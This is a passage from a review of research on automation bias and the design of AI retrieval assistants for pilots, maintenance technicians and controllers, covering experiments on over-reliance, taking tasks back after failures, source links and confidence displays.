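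The experiment also cannot show why LISA did better. LISA spoke without being asked, was brief and had live data from the aircraft. It also drew on accident reports, and the scenarios recreated accidents. A chatbot that gave short answers and could read the engine gauge might have closed much of the gap, and so might a printed card reading "flaps up, use runway 27, check for 2,650 rpm". The researchers were testing their own design against one they described as naive.

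The group sizes are uncertain too. Eleven pilots had the chatbot, which leaves twelve without it, but 80% of twelve is not a whole number. The paper includes only pilots who agreed to fly, so some may have refused, which Arnold and colleagues call a natural and safe choice. If more pilots refused in one group than in the other, the results leave out some of the best decisions. Even so, the difference between none and 80% is too large to attribute to chance. The study gives good reason to think that an accurate, timely warning can help a pilot who has not noticed a problem, but much weaker evidence about how often a chatbot leads pilots into one.

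### Doctors who answered before seeing the advice

Recent experiments in other professions have found much lower rates of commission errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

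The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had first answered correctly without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

Most advice in this experiment did not simply win or lose. Researchers often describe partial influence with a measure called the weight of advice:

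weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own estimate did. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure.

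Averaging two conflicting values makes no sense for most maintenance lookups, although it is often a good way to estimate a quantity because independent errors partly cancel out. A technician who finds one torque value in the assistant's answer and another in the manual should not tighten the bolt to the average.

Pathologists who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided answers relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which less experienced physicians were also more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Expertise doesn't remove the effect, though. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical decision tools raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%.

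### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all with some university education and aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

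On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are calculated over all trials with these pictures, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

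Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The adjustment accounted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people learned a good deal about AI in between.

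Cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested as when it said testing was still under way. The matched public sample changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. This suggests that telling skilled users how well a tool has performed on a particular task can affect how they use it, though such information is easier to notice in a survey than in a release note.

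The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be serious disuse. The figure is doubtful because Kahn and colleagues seem to have included trials where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping a correct answer that the AI has confirmed is not rejecting its advice. I infer this from the number of trials in the calculation, which nearly equals the total number of easy trials with AI advice.

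### What experience protects against

The professional pilots in the 1998 experiment had far more relevant experience than Skitka's students, yet nearly all of them acted on the false alert. The pathologists and cadets did much better, so rank or training alone cannot explain the pattern. The studies also count errors differently. The pathologists' 7% counts only answers that were initially right, whereas the students' 65% is a share of all the wrong instructions they received.

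The experiments also differ in when the advice came. The pathologists and cadets gave their own answers before they saw the AI's. Skitka's students received an instruction while they were steering, and the pilots saw a fire message before they had formed any view about the engine. Someone who has already reached an answer can notice that the advice conflicts with it. This would explain why experts did well in some studies and badly in others, but it is an inference, because no experiment here varied the order while keeping the task and the people the same.

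Experience would then help mainly when it supplies a correct first answer. The two pilots who asked about flaps had a first answer from training that was wrong for the G36, so the chatbot's agreement made matters worse. An experienced technician who moves to an unfamiliar aircraft faces the same risk, and may feel more confident than a novice who knows to read the whole page.

In many lookups, the person has even less to compare the tool's answer with. A technician usually asks for a torque value because they do not know it. The error rates of 7% and 8% come from people who could judge the image or the aircraft for themselves, so errors are probably more common when airline staff have no answer of their own.

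## Handing the search to the tool and taking it back

A lookup with a retrieval assistant can involve three handoffs. The user gives the tool a question, the tool returns an answer, and if the tool fails, the user has to take the search back. The tool can only work with what the user gives it, and a user who doesn't already know the answer depends on what the tool returns. Most research on taking a task back uses students and simulated control tasks. Evidence about the first two handoffs is more limited and comes mainly from descriptions of prototypes.

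### What the request has to include

When a technician asks a colleague about a brake valve, the colleague can see which aircraft they are standing under. A retrieval assistant has only the words of the question and whatever data its developers have connected to it. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, as in these made-up requests:

| Missing from the request | What the user asks | What the tool may return |
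|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | "Flap setting for take-off?" | The usual setting for a training aircraft |
| Configuration | "How do I replace the brake valve?" | Steps for aircraft without a later modification |
| Phase of flight | "Two hydraulic pumps have failed" | Advice for cruise, when the aircraft is about to land |
| Purpose | "Brake valve" | The removal task, when the technician wants to inspect it |

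To find the right page in a paper manual, a technician has to decide what they need the information for. Ha and colleagues explain that the Cessna manual numbers each unit by chapter, subsystem and unit. Pages 1 to 99 describe the unit and how it works, and each kind of job, such as troubleshooting, servicing or inspection, has its own block of 100 pages. A technician who types a question instead can leave that purpose out without noticing.

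A good search method can make up for some poor wording. For example, one manufacturer may call a part a "washer" while another calls it a "spacer". A keyword search for one term will miss the other, but a vector search should miss it less often. However, no search method can work out a serial number that the user left out.

Including the aircraft in the request is not enough either. In the MIT simulator study, Arnold and colleagues gave the chatbot the aircraft type and both airports in its standing instructions, but the two pilots who asked about flaps still got the rule for training aircraft. A developer who adds a box for the tail number should test whether it changes the answers, for example, by asking the same question about two aircraft that need different procedures.

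### LeRAAT and who starts the exchange

Software can fill in much of the request automatically. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe a cockpit assistant that they built at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320neo. It uses RAG with the language model GPT-4o, and it has three states:

- In the armed state, the software monitors the aircraft's warnings and cautions, and nobody has asked for anything yet.
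- In the active state, it gives advice on the current situation. A master warning or master caution, the cockpit's general alerts, can start this without the pilot, or the pilot can start it from the screen.
- In the interactive state, the pilot asks questions, and the software keeps the earlier conversation so that the pilot doesn't have to repeat the details.

Each request to the language model includes flight data, all the messages on the aircraft's central warning display, and the runways and weather at nearby airports. The software also retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the documents.

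Schlichting and colleagues tried this in two scenarios. In the first, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The warning started the exchange, and the flight data supplied the phase of flight, which the pilot had no time to type. The assistant advised landing because more systems might fail if the flight continued. In the second, on a flight from Miami to San Francisco, the pilot noticed an imbalance between the fuel tanks and started the exchange. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports the aircraft could divert to.

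An assistant that waits for a master warning can miss a failure that doesn't trigger one. The failing engine in the MIT study triggered no warning and showed only as a low reading on one gauge, so such an assistant would have stayed in the armed state unless the pilot already suspected something.

A pilot may also know less about what is in an automatic request than in a typed question. If the software sends hundreds of values, the pilot may not know that one came from a faulty fuel sensor. This is an inference from the design, and LeRAAT's trial did not test it.

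Three professional pilots flew the two scenarios. They liked the way the assistant compared nearby airports, and all three wanted to speak to it instead of typing. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its advice resolved the situation sooner, but with only three pilots, this is weak evidence that the assistant helped.

### The Learjet trial

The same laboratory then tested an assistant in flight with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The university's own account, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes a RAG system on an iPad that searches checklists and manuals. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. FlightGlobal identifies the pilots as test pilot students. The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected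 workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing system failures.

In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish a paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. So far, the trial shows that pilots can use such a tool in a real cockpit, but not whether it helps them.

The order of the flights will matter when the results come out. If every pilot flew without the assistant first, practice alone could make the flight with the assistant look better. Test pilot students are also trained to find faults in new equipment, so they may catch errors that an ordinary crew would miss. The trial can show how people take a search back only if the assistant failed during some flights. One member of the test team said the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what they asked next. That understanding may be more useful than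 the workload scores, because nobody has good data on how pilots phrase requests under pressure.

Two other trials are at a similar stage. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that Beacon AI's assistant, Murdock, flew for 20 hours on three KC-46A tankers in August and September. It takes data directly from the aircraft's avionics, so crews presumably have less to type. The report relies on a company statement and contains no performance results. In Europe, the JARVIS project has tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator while they used its digital assistant. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the measurements, but the results are still to come. Eye tracking could show whether pilots keep looking at the instruments once an assistant summarises them.

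### What the reply has to include

A useful reply includes the source, revision and effectivity so that the user can check the answer without repeating the search. A technician who gets a torque value without them has to find the page before checking anything, so the tool has saved very little time.

The reply should also state what the tool did not search. LeRAAT ranked airports by runway length, weather and distance, but it did not have the NOTAMs, which the pilots who tried it asked for. It could therefore have recommended an airport whose only suitable runway had closed for the night. A detailed comparison of five airports looks complete unless it includes a line such as "NOTAMs not searched", which would also tell the pilot what to check next.

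In maintenance, the tool may leave out most of a job. Ha and colleagues cite earlier research in which work on a connector in the A320's anti-skid braking system required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 supplementary documents. Their own tool passes five pages to the language model. That could be enough for one step of the job, but a reply presented as the whole procedure would omit much of the work.

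Finally, the reply should indicate how likely it is to be right, and about what. Suppose a tool finds the right page 93% of the time, reads that page correctly 95% of the time, and the page applies to the user's aircraft 97% of the time. If these are independent, the chance that the whole reply is right is

0.93 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.86

A label of "93%" would be true of the search, but most users would apply it to the answer. The figure also has to be calibrated, so that about 86 of every 100 replies marked "86%" are right. Schlichting and colleagues say they are still working on confidence measures.

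### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who hand a task to automation are often slow to take it back when the automation fails. Psychologists call them "out of the loop": they no longer follow the task closely enough to take over promptly. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) attributes the problem to a possible loss of skill and of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them.

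Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, an older kind of AI program that imitates a specialist's decisions, until it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing, in which people received the system's conclusions instead of working through the information themselves.

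The harm they measured was delay. A technician can often spare an extra minute, but a pilot on final approach with two failed hydraulic pumps may not be able to.

### More automation, worse recovery

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out whether this problem grows with the degree of automation. They used four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, and counted automation as higher in degree if it did more of the work within a stage or took on a later stage. They expected to find what they called the lumberjack effect, named because a taller tree falls harder, in which more automation improves routine work but makes performance worse after a failure.

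For each experiment they calculated Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares manual work, low automation and high automation, which makes three pairs of conditions. If people do worse after a failure with more automation in all three pairs, τ is −1. If they do better with more automation in one pair, τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the τ values across experiments.

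| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These values show how consistently a measure rose or fell, so −0.34 does not mean performance dropped by 34%. Nine experiments included a breakdown. In five of them, performance after the breakdown was worse with more automation, in three it showed almost no relation to the amount of automation, and in one it was better with more automation.

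Some researchers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this a common assumption that few studies had tested systematically. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation that improved routine work without also doing some harm.

It did find an apparent sharp drop in performance after a breakdown when automation recommended or chose an action instead of only analysing information. The average τ for this comparison was −0.90. The result would matter a great deal for retrieval assistants, but the evidence is weak. Six experiments compared these kinds of automation, and only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both experiments.

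### The dispute over expert operators

Most people in these experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the idea with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped the operators run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, so it was closer to a retrieval assistant or an electronic checklist than most laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that more automation made the operators worse at handling failures, and argued that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

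*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the aid fails. In the experiment, a valve in the plant stuck open while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. The paper also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

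The point about the valve is convincing. But Wickens and colleagues also conceded that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they called the question open. Both sides may be right, since a good assistant could help a crew handle an engine fault but leave them less able to cope when the assistant itself fails.

### How far this applies to a lookup

A tool that returns a list of pages stays within the early stages of automation, where failures seem to do less harm. A tool that returns a single set of steps in effect chooses the action, and those two experiments suggest that its failures would leave people worse off, though nobody has tested this with retrieval assistants.

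The tasks also differ in what happens while the person is not watching. In a typical control-room experiment, levels and temperatures keep changing, so a person who takes over has to catch up. A technician who takes over a search from a failed tool has lost some time, but the manual hasn't changed in the meantime. The classic out-of-the-loop problem is therefore probably mild for most hangar lookups.

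Taking back the search is likely to be harder for a dispatcher whose tool has been filtering notices for six flights since the start of the shift. If the tool stops, the dispatcher has to find out what has changed on all six routes while the flights continue. A pilot whose tool stops during an emergency has the same problem and less time to solve it.

### Announced and silent failures

The meta-analysis covered complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. A retrieval assistant fails this way when it loses its connection, returns an empty list or abstains (declines to answer because the evidence is too weak). The user knows at once that they have to take over the search. When a failure is silent, the user has no reason to take over, so being able to do so quickly doesn't help.

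Abstaining turns some silent failures into announced ones, but users then have to search by hand. Suppose a tool gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 lookups. Its developers then set it to abstain when its confidence is low, and it withholds 80 answers, of which 35 would have been wrong, leaving 15 silent failures. Users have to do 80 searches by hand, including 45 where the tool had the right answer. At 6 minutes each, the average that Jo's technicians gave for an ordinary lookup, that takes 8 hours, or about 14 minutes for each silent failure avoided. If users would have caught half of those errors anyway, it takes about 27 minutes for each error that would have got through. The extra time is worth spending for brakes and flight controls, but may not be for warranty forms.

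A user can also misread an abstention. "No caution found" might mean the manual has no caution or that the search missed it. The split procedure in the Cessna manual showed that a caution can be three pages away from the steps it belongs to. A safer message would name the sections the tool searched and leave the technician to read the rest.

### Losing the place and losing the skill

A technician who takes back a search after only reading an answer on a screen lacks the context that comes from browsing the manual. They don't already know the chapter, haven't passed the neighbouring tasks and haven't had the chance to notice a list of serial numbers. No study seems to have timed technicians after a retrieval assistant failed, so how much this slows them down is unknown. It would help if a tool that abstained still gave the most likely chapter and unit number, so that the technician could continue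 from there.

In the cockpit, a pilot may have to take over from an assistant partway through a checklist. If the assistant stops after reading out the sixth item, the pilot needs to know which items the crew has done. LeRAAT keeps the conversation on a server, so a lost connection could leave the pilot without the record just when they need it.

People may also get worse at searching because they do it less. The closest evidence comes from air traffic control. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in several countries, including the US, the UK and South Africa, for a doctorate. In a 2026 allAfrica article, Hendrikse reports that the survey found overreliance on automation, fading manual skills, and higher workload for controllers when the automation failed. The article gives no figures. The survey recorded what controllers said about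 skills rather than testing them, and those skills were in controlling traffic, not finding a page.

It is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one, that search skill decays in the same way. Jo's technicians remembered being much slower as juniors, which suggests that people learn to search a manual through practice. Experienced technicians who start using an assistant could lose this skill, and new technicians who have one from the first day may never acquire it. Testing experienced staff would not reveal the second problem.

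Slower searching would also mean that each abstention takes more staff time. If each of the 80 searches in the example took a junior 15 minutes instead of 6, the total would rise from 8 hours to 20. Staff would complain more about a tool that abstains, and a manager might ask the developers to make it answer more often. Silent failures would increase at a time when fewer people could find the right page without the tool.

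This is an argument for keeping up the skill, but it has limits. Technicians with a digital manual already use keyword search instead of the chapter system, and few people would want to take that away. They probably need to keep a narrower set of skills: knowing how the manual is organised, recognising the right task when they see it, and checking effectivity.

### Passing the answer to the next person

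The person who asks the question may not be the one who acts on the answer. Suppose a night-shift technician asks the assistant for a torque value, and the reply includes the page, the revision and the aircraft it applies to. The technician intends to check the value, but the shift ends first, so they write only the value in the log for the day shift. The next technician sees it in a colleague's handwriting and will probably assume the colleague read it in the manual.

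The night technician knew that the number came from an AI tool and that nobody had checked it, but the log entry omits both facts. The day technician may therefore trust the entry more than they would have trusted the tool. This case is hypothetical, but maintenance organisations already know that information goes missing at shift changes.

In *Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance*, Dela Peña (2026) tried to measure how much of it survives, using the text of a maintenance organisation's electronic logs. The measures include how much vague wording an entry contains, whether it identifies the objects and times it refers to, how often staff read critical instructions back, and whether information persists into the next shift.

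After a baseline period, software began flagging weak entries, but only as advice. In a later phase, it also prompted staff to acknowledge entries or read them back. Sign-off errors fell when the flags began and fell further when the prompts were added. Because the phases came in a fixed order, part of the second fall could be a delayed effect of the flags. Dela Peña adjusted for existing trends, workload and season, which makes the result more credible but can't fully separate the effect of the prompts from that of the flags.

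Flags like these could help with AI answers by catching a torque value that has no page reference. A read-back would help less, because it only confirms that the day technician received the number the night technician wrote down. A wrong number will pass if both technicians repeat it accurately.

Controllers have a harder version of this problem, because they brief the person relieving them while traffic continues. Suppose a controller asks an assistant when a restricted area opens to traffic, and the answer is 14:00. During the briefing, the controller says, "The area opens at two." If a new notice moves the opening to 16:00, the relieving controller has no reason to look for it, because the first controller didn't say that the time came from a notice.

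A written note would preserve more, but only if it includes the source. A time jotted on paper has no link back to the notice, and Hendrikse reports that controllers still favour paper over electronic flight strips because typing can slow them down when they are busy.

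## How interface design changes checking

The layout of a retrieval tool's screen affects how much work it takes to check an answer and whether users check it at all. An answer shown without its source can be hard to check, like a torque value logged without a page reference. A few experiments on this included pilots and technicians, but the larger ones used members of the public. Those larger experiments are better evidence of the direction of a design's effect than of its size among licensed staff.

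### Links to sources

Many tools list links under the answer. The links should encourage verification because the user no longer has to find the source, but people may take them as a sign of quality and never open them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both possibilities with 308 US adults recruited online. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. Some answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with both and some with neither.

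| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Opened a link when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | no links |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | no links |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 22.1% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose surprising facts that fewer than half of an earlier group had got right. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed.

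Links led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. But people with links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and fewer than three in ten opened a link. Links also raised people's average confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

When Theta gave no explanation, links made people spend about 11 seconds longer on questions it answered correctly and 30 seconds longer on those it got wrong. That is a good pattern, since the extra effort went mostly where people needed it.

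These participants had no relevant training and lost nothing by being wrong. A technician has more reason to open the source and knows how to read it, but may have an aircraft due out in 40 minutes. A link to the right manual page would take less effort to use than the links in the experiment, which led to whole web pages.

### The passage beside the answer

A tool can show the source next to its answer, so the user doesn't have to click to see it. Rejc (2026) tested this arrangement in *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, using a task that resembles maintenance. Eighteen volunteers mixed coloured water using pumps and vessels while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which adds images to the wearer's view of the room. A chat assistant gave them instructions, and the headset showed the relevant page of the manual beside the chat.

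In the first task, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps, while the manual was correct throughout. Eleven of the 18 volunteers followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Overall, the volunteers followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions they received, or 39%.

The headset also tracked their eyes. People who followed wrong instructions looked at the manual for an average of 333 seconds during that task, compared with 289 seconds for those who followed none. The difference was not statistically significant, but it offers no evidence that the first group failed to look. They may have used the page to find the right part of the machine without comparing its text with the assistant's.

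Rejc reports that people who trusted the assistant more looked at the manual less, and takes this to mean they verified less. This is doubtful because time spent on the manual did not predict who followed the errors. The analysis also seems to treat each person's three tasks as independent observations, which would make the link between trust and looking at the manual appear more certain than it is.

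Trust correlated with following errors (0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the volunteers gave these trust ratings after the task. Those who followed errors and those who did not had given similar average ratings beforehand, 3.14 and 2.98 out of 5. Afterwards, the averages were 2.92 and 2.17. Much of the correlation could therefore come from people losing trust once they spotted an error.

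An earlier experiment on the same equipment shows another drawback. One group of 18 had only the manual, and another also had a highly accurate assistant. In the first task, the group with the assistant looked at the manual for 151 seconds on average, compared with 281 seconds for the other group. An assistant is meant to save some of that time, but spending less time on the manual also leaves less time to notice a warning.

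Putting the correct page in front of people was not enough to prevent every error. The experiment cannot show whether the page prevented some errors, because nobody tested the faulty assistant without it. The volunteers were aged 20 to 42, and hardly any had used an augmented-reality assistant before. Technicians would know their equipment far better.

A tool could highlight the exact sentence behind each step, which would make it quicker to compare the step with its source. But a highlight draws attention away from the rest of the page, including any caution the tool missed.

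### Salience, placement and layers

Where information appears on a screen affects whether people use it. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) reviewed this for NASA in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*. Their evidence comes from cockpit displays, alerts and decision aids that predate AI chatbots.

The review uses "salience" for how strongly something attracts attention. Central placement, bright lights and sounds all increase it. But a salient item can also draw attention away from others the pilot needs. If a retrieval assistant prints a torque value in large bold type and the effectivity in small grey type below, users can easily take the value and forget to check that it applies to their aircraft.

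Information can also be on the screen but in the wrong place. Mosier and colleagues describe displays that scatter related facts, hide critical ones or show so much that nothing stands out. Some experiments suggest that pilots perform worse once clutter passes a threshold. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by putting the source, revision, effectivity, warnings and confidence score all on one tablet screen.

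Designers usually reduce clutter by putting details in layers that the user opens when needed, but people then see only the top layer. According to the review, decision aids often show only what a designer thought necessary, which makes it hard for pilots to judge whether the advice is accurate or complete. Effectivity belongs on the top layer because the user has to check it every time, while a list of the other passages the tool searched could go underneath.

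The form in which information is displayed also affects checking. In an A320 that crashed near Strasbourg, a setting for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees looked very much like one for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Pictures and symbols suit information that people must recognise quickly, whereas text and numbers need slower analysis. A tool that presents a table of limits as a green tick may encourage users to glance at the tick when they should read the table.

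Pilots can sometimes check a reading at a glance. One of the four experienced pilots interviewed for Zhang, Liu and Hußmann's *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* said he checks only whether the hydraulic pressure needle is in the green range, not the exact pressure. Another explained that each checklist step has an expected response, so a pilot can notice when a step has not worked. A retrieval assistant could similarly show the aircraft's serial number next to the range of serial numbers the procedure covers, so that a mismatch stands out. This would make checking effectivity much quicker, as long as the range came straight from the manual and not from the language model.

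### A ranked list instead of one answer

A list of candidates reminds the user that the search might have gone wrong and gives them options to compare. Jo's search tool, for example, lists ten task titles and never writes a procedure. The technician can preview a task before opening it in the airline's approved viewer, which the tool leaves unchanged.

A vision-language model, which reads text from images, makes the preview by copying each page of the manual. In a test on 40 manuals, it got about 1.9% of characters wrong. That is accurate enough for a technician to recognise a task, but one wrong digit in a torque value could damage an aircraft. A technician in a hurry might work from the preview, so it would be safer to leave out the numbers or make it too short to work from.

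Typing errors did little harm on Jo's benchmark of more than 49,000 synthetic questions once a language model had re-ranked the results. For questions about the maintenance manual, keyword search put the right task in the top five 87.6% of the time, but only 63.4% when the questions contained typing errors. With re-ranking by Llama 3.3, the rate fell only from 91.8% to 89.0%. This tolerance for errors matters for people who type on a tablet with gloves or greasy hands.

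The ten licensed technicians in the trial had between one and ten years' experience. Each searched an English manual for ten tasks, once with questions in English and once with questions in Korean.

| | English | Korean | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right task in top five | 88.7% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Right task in top ten | 95.9% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Average time | 14.2 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

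The re-ranking model used in the trial had scored 90.8% for the top five results on the benchmark, but the technicians got 86.3% for the top five in the trial. Most of that gap comes from the Korean searches. Jo says the trial's 90.9% agrees with the benchmark, but that figure is for the top ten.

The trial did not measure checking. Technicians opened the manual page and confirmed that they had found the right task, a step included in the 18 seconds, but they knew the title in advance. More than half of the successful searches took ten seconds or less, which is enough time to recognise a title but hardly enough to read a procedure. Jo also did not plant plausible wrong results, so the trial cannot show how often a technician would accept one.

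In one of the failures, a technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where "l2" is the code for the second door on the left. The tool didn't find the official title, "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". The technician in the trial knew that the right title was missing, but someone in a hangar might choose the most plausible title from a list of several ceiling panels.

A longer list takes longer to read but includes the right task more often. In nine of the 197 searches, the right task was between sixth and tenth place, so a list of five would have left it out. The trial still gives good reason to prefer this design for approved data, because every choice leads to the manual's own text. It did not show whether technicians would read beyond the first title.

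### Recommending an airport or supporting the pilot's reasoning

A tool can also help someone decide without recommending an option. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots flew a simulated A320 and had to choose another airport when they could not continue to their destination.

The pilots all used a tablet app with a map and a table of nearby airports, including weather, runways and fuel on arrival. Each pilot had one of four versions. The basic version gave only this information, and only once something had gone wrong. The recommending version ranked the airports and marked up to three as suggestions. The continuous version made no suggestions but was available throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red. The last version combined continuous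 support with recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg while the flight was on its way there. The app ranked Hanover, the usual alternative, first. But every other flight to Hamburg would also have to divert, so Hanover was likely to fill up. The app did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed.

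| Version of the app | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining pilots avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer.

Recommendations drew pilots to Hanover, and the difference between six pilots and one would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). The evidence for continuous support is weaker. Even if continuous support were no better than recommendations, a gap of six to four or wider would appear about 30% of the time with groups this small. The last column shows that two of the pilots with the basic version avoided Hanover without having thought about traffic, which also complicates the result.

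Continuous support introduced its own bias. The app marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots considered the wetness no problem, but several said they found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. NASA's reviewers had warned about this effect of salience.

Recommendations did not save more time than continuous support. After an engine failure, recommendations saved pilots about 85 seconds on average compared with the basic version, continuous support saved 99 seconds, and the combination saved 119 seconds. The 85-second saving was not statistically significant. In the Hamburg scenario, times did not differ reliably between versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the time pilots spent reviewing a recommendation cancelled out the time it saved.

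The order of a list can also act as a recommendation. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, many pilots looked only at the first airport in the table, even in versions that just sorted airports by flying time. Nearly every pilot chose Casablanca, with or without AI, which was probably sensible because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro. But the pilots' focus on the first airport suggests that technicians under pressure may treat a ranked list as a single answer.

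Like the technicians in Jo's trial, these participants were licensed staff doing a task from their own job. But they flew alone, without the second pilot who might have asked about traffic, and the recommendations came from a scoring formula rather than a language model. When asked what they valued, 30 of the 32 participants mentioned having so much information in one place, which even the basic version provided.

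### Confidence displays

A confidence score should help users focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues review earlier experiments and consider confidence scores more promising than explanations, because in several experiments people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its confidence. However, a model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

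Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and users check half of the answers at random. They make 500 checks and look at 10 of the wrong answers on average. The developers then add a "low confidence" label to 100 answers, including 12 of the wrong ones. If users now check every labelled answer and a random fifth of the rest, they make only 280 checks but look at 13.6 wrong answers on average.

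If the label flags only 4 of the 20 wrong answers, the same checking behaviour covers 7.2 of them, fewer than before, because the label's absence reassures people about the other 900 answers. This could easily happen with a retrieval assistant. A page for the wrong version of an aircraft may match the question perfectly, so the tool would be unlikely to report low confidence.

How people respond to a warning system depends on how it tends to fail. In experiments that Mosier and colleagues reviewed, people whose system gave many false alarms began to ignore it. People whose system often missed problems watched the instruments more closely but neglected other tasks, and they responded to its alarms so quickly that they were probably not verifying them. People will probably also begin to ignore a confidence label that appears on half of all answers.

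### Explanations

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and to feel more confident in both cases. This happened even though seeing the reasons for an answer should help people notice when those reasons are bad.

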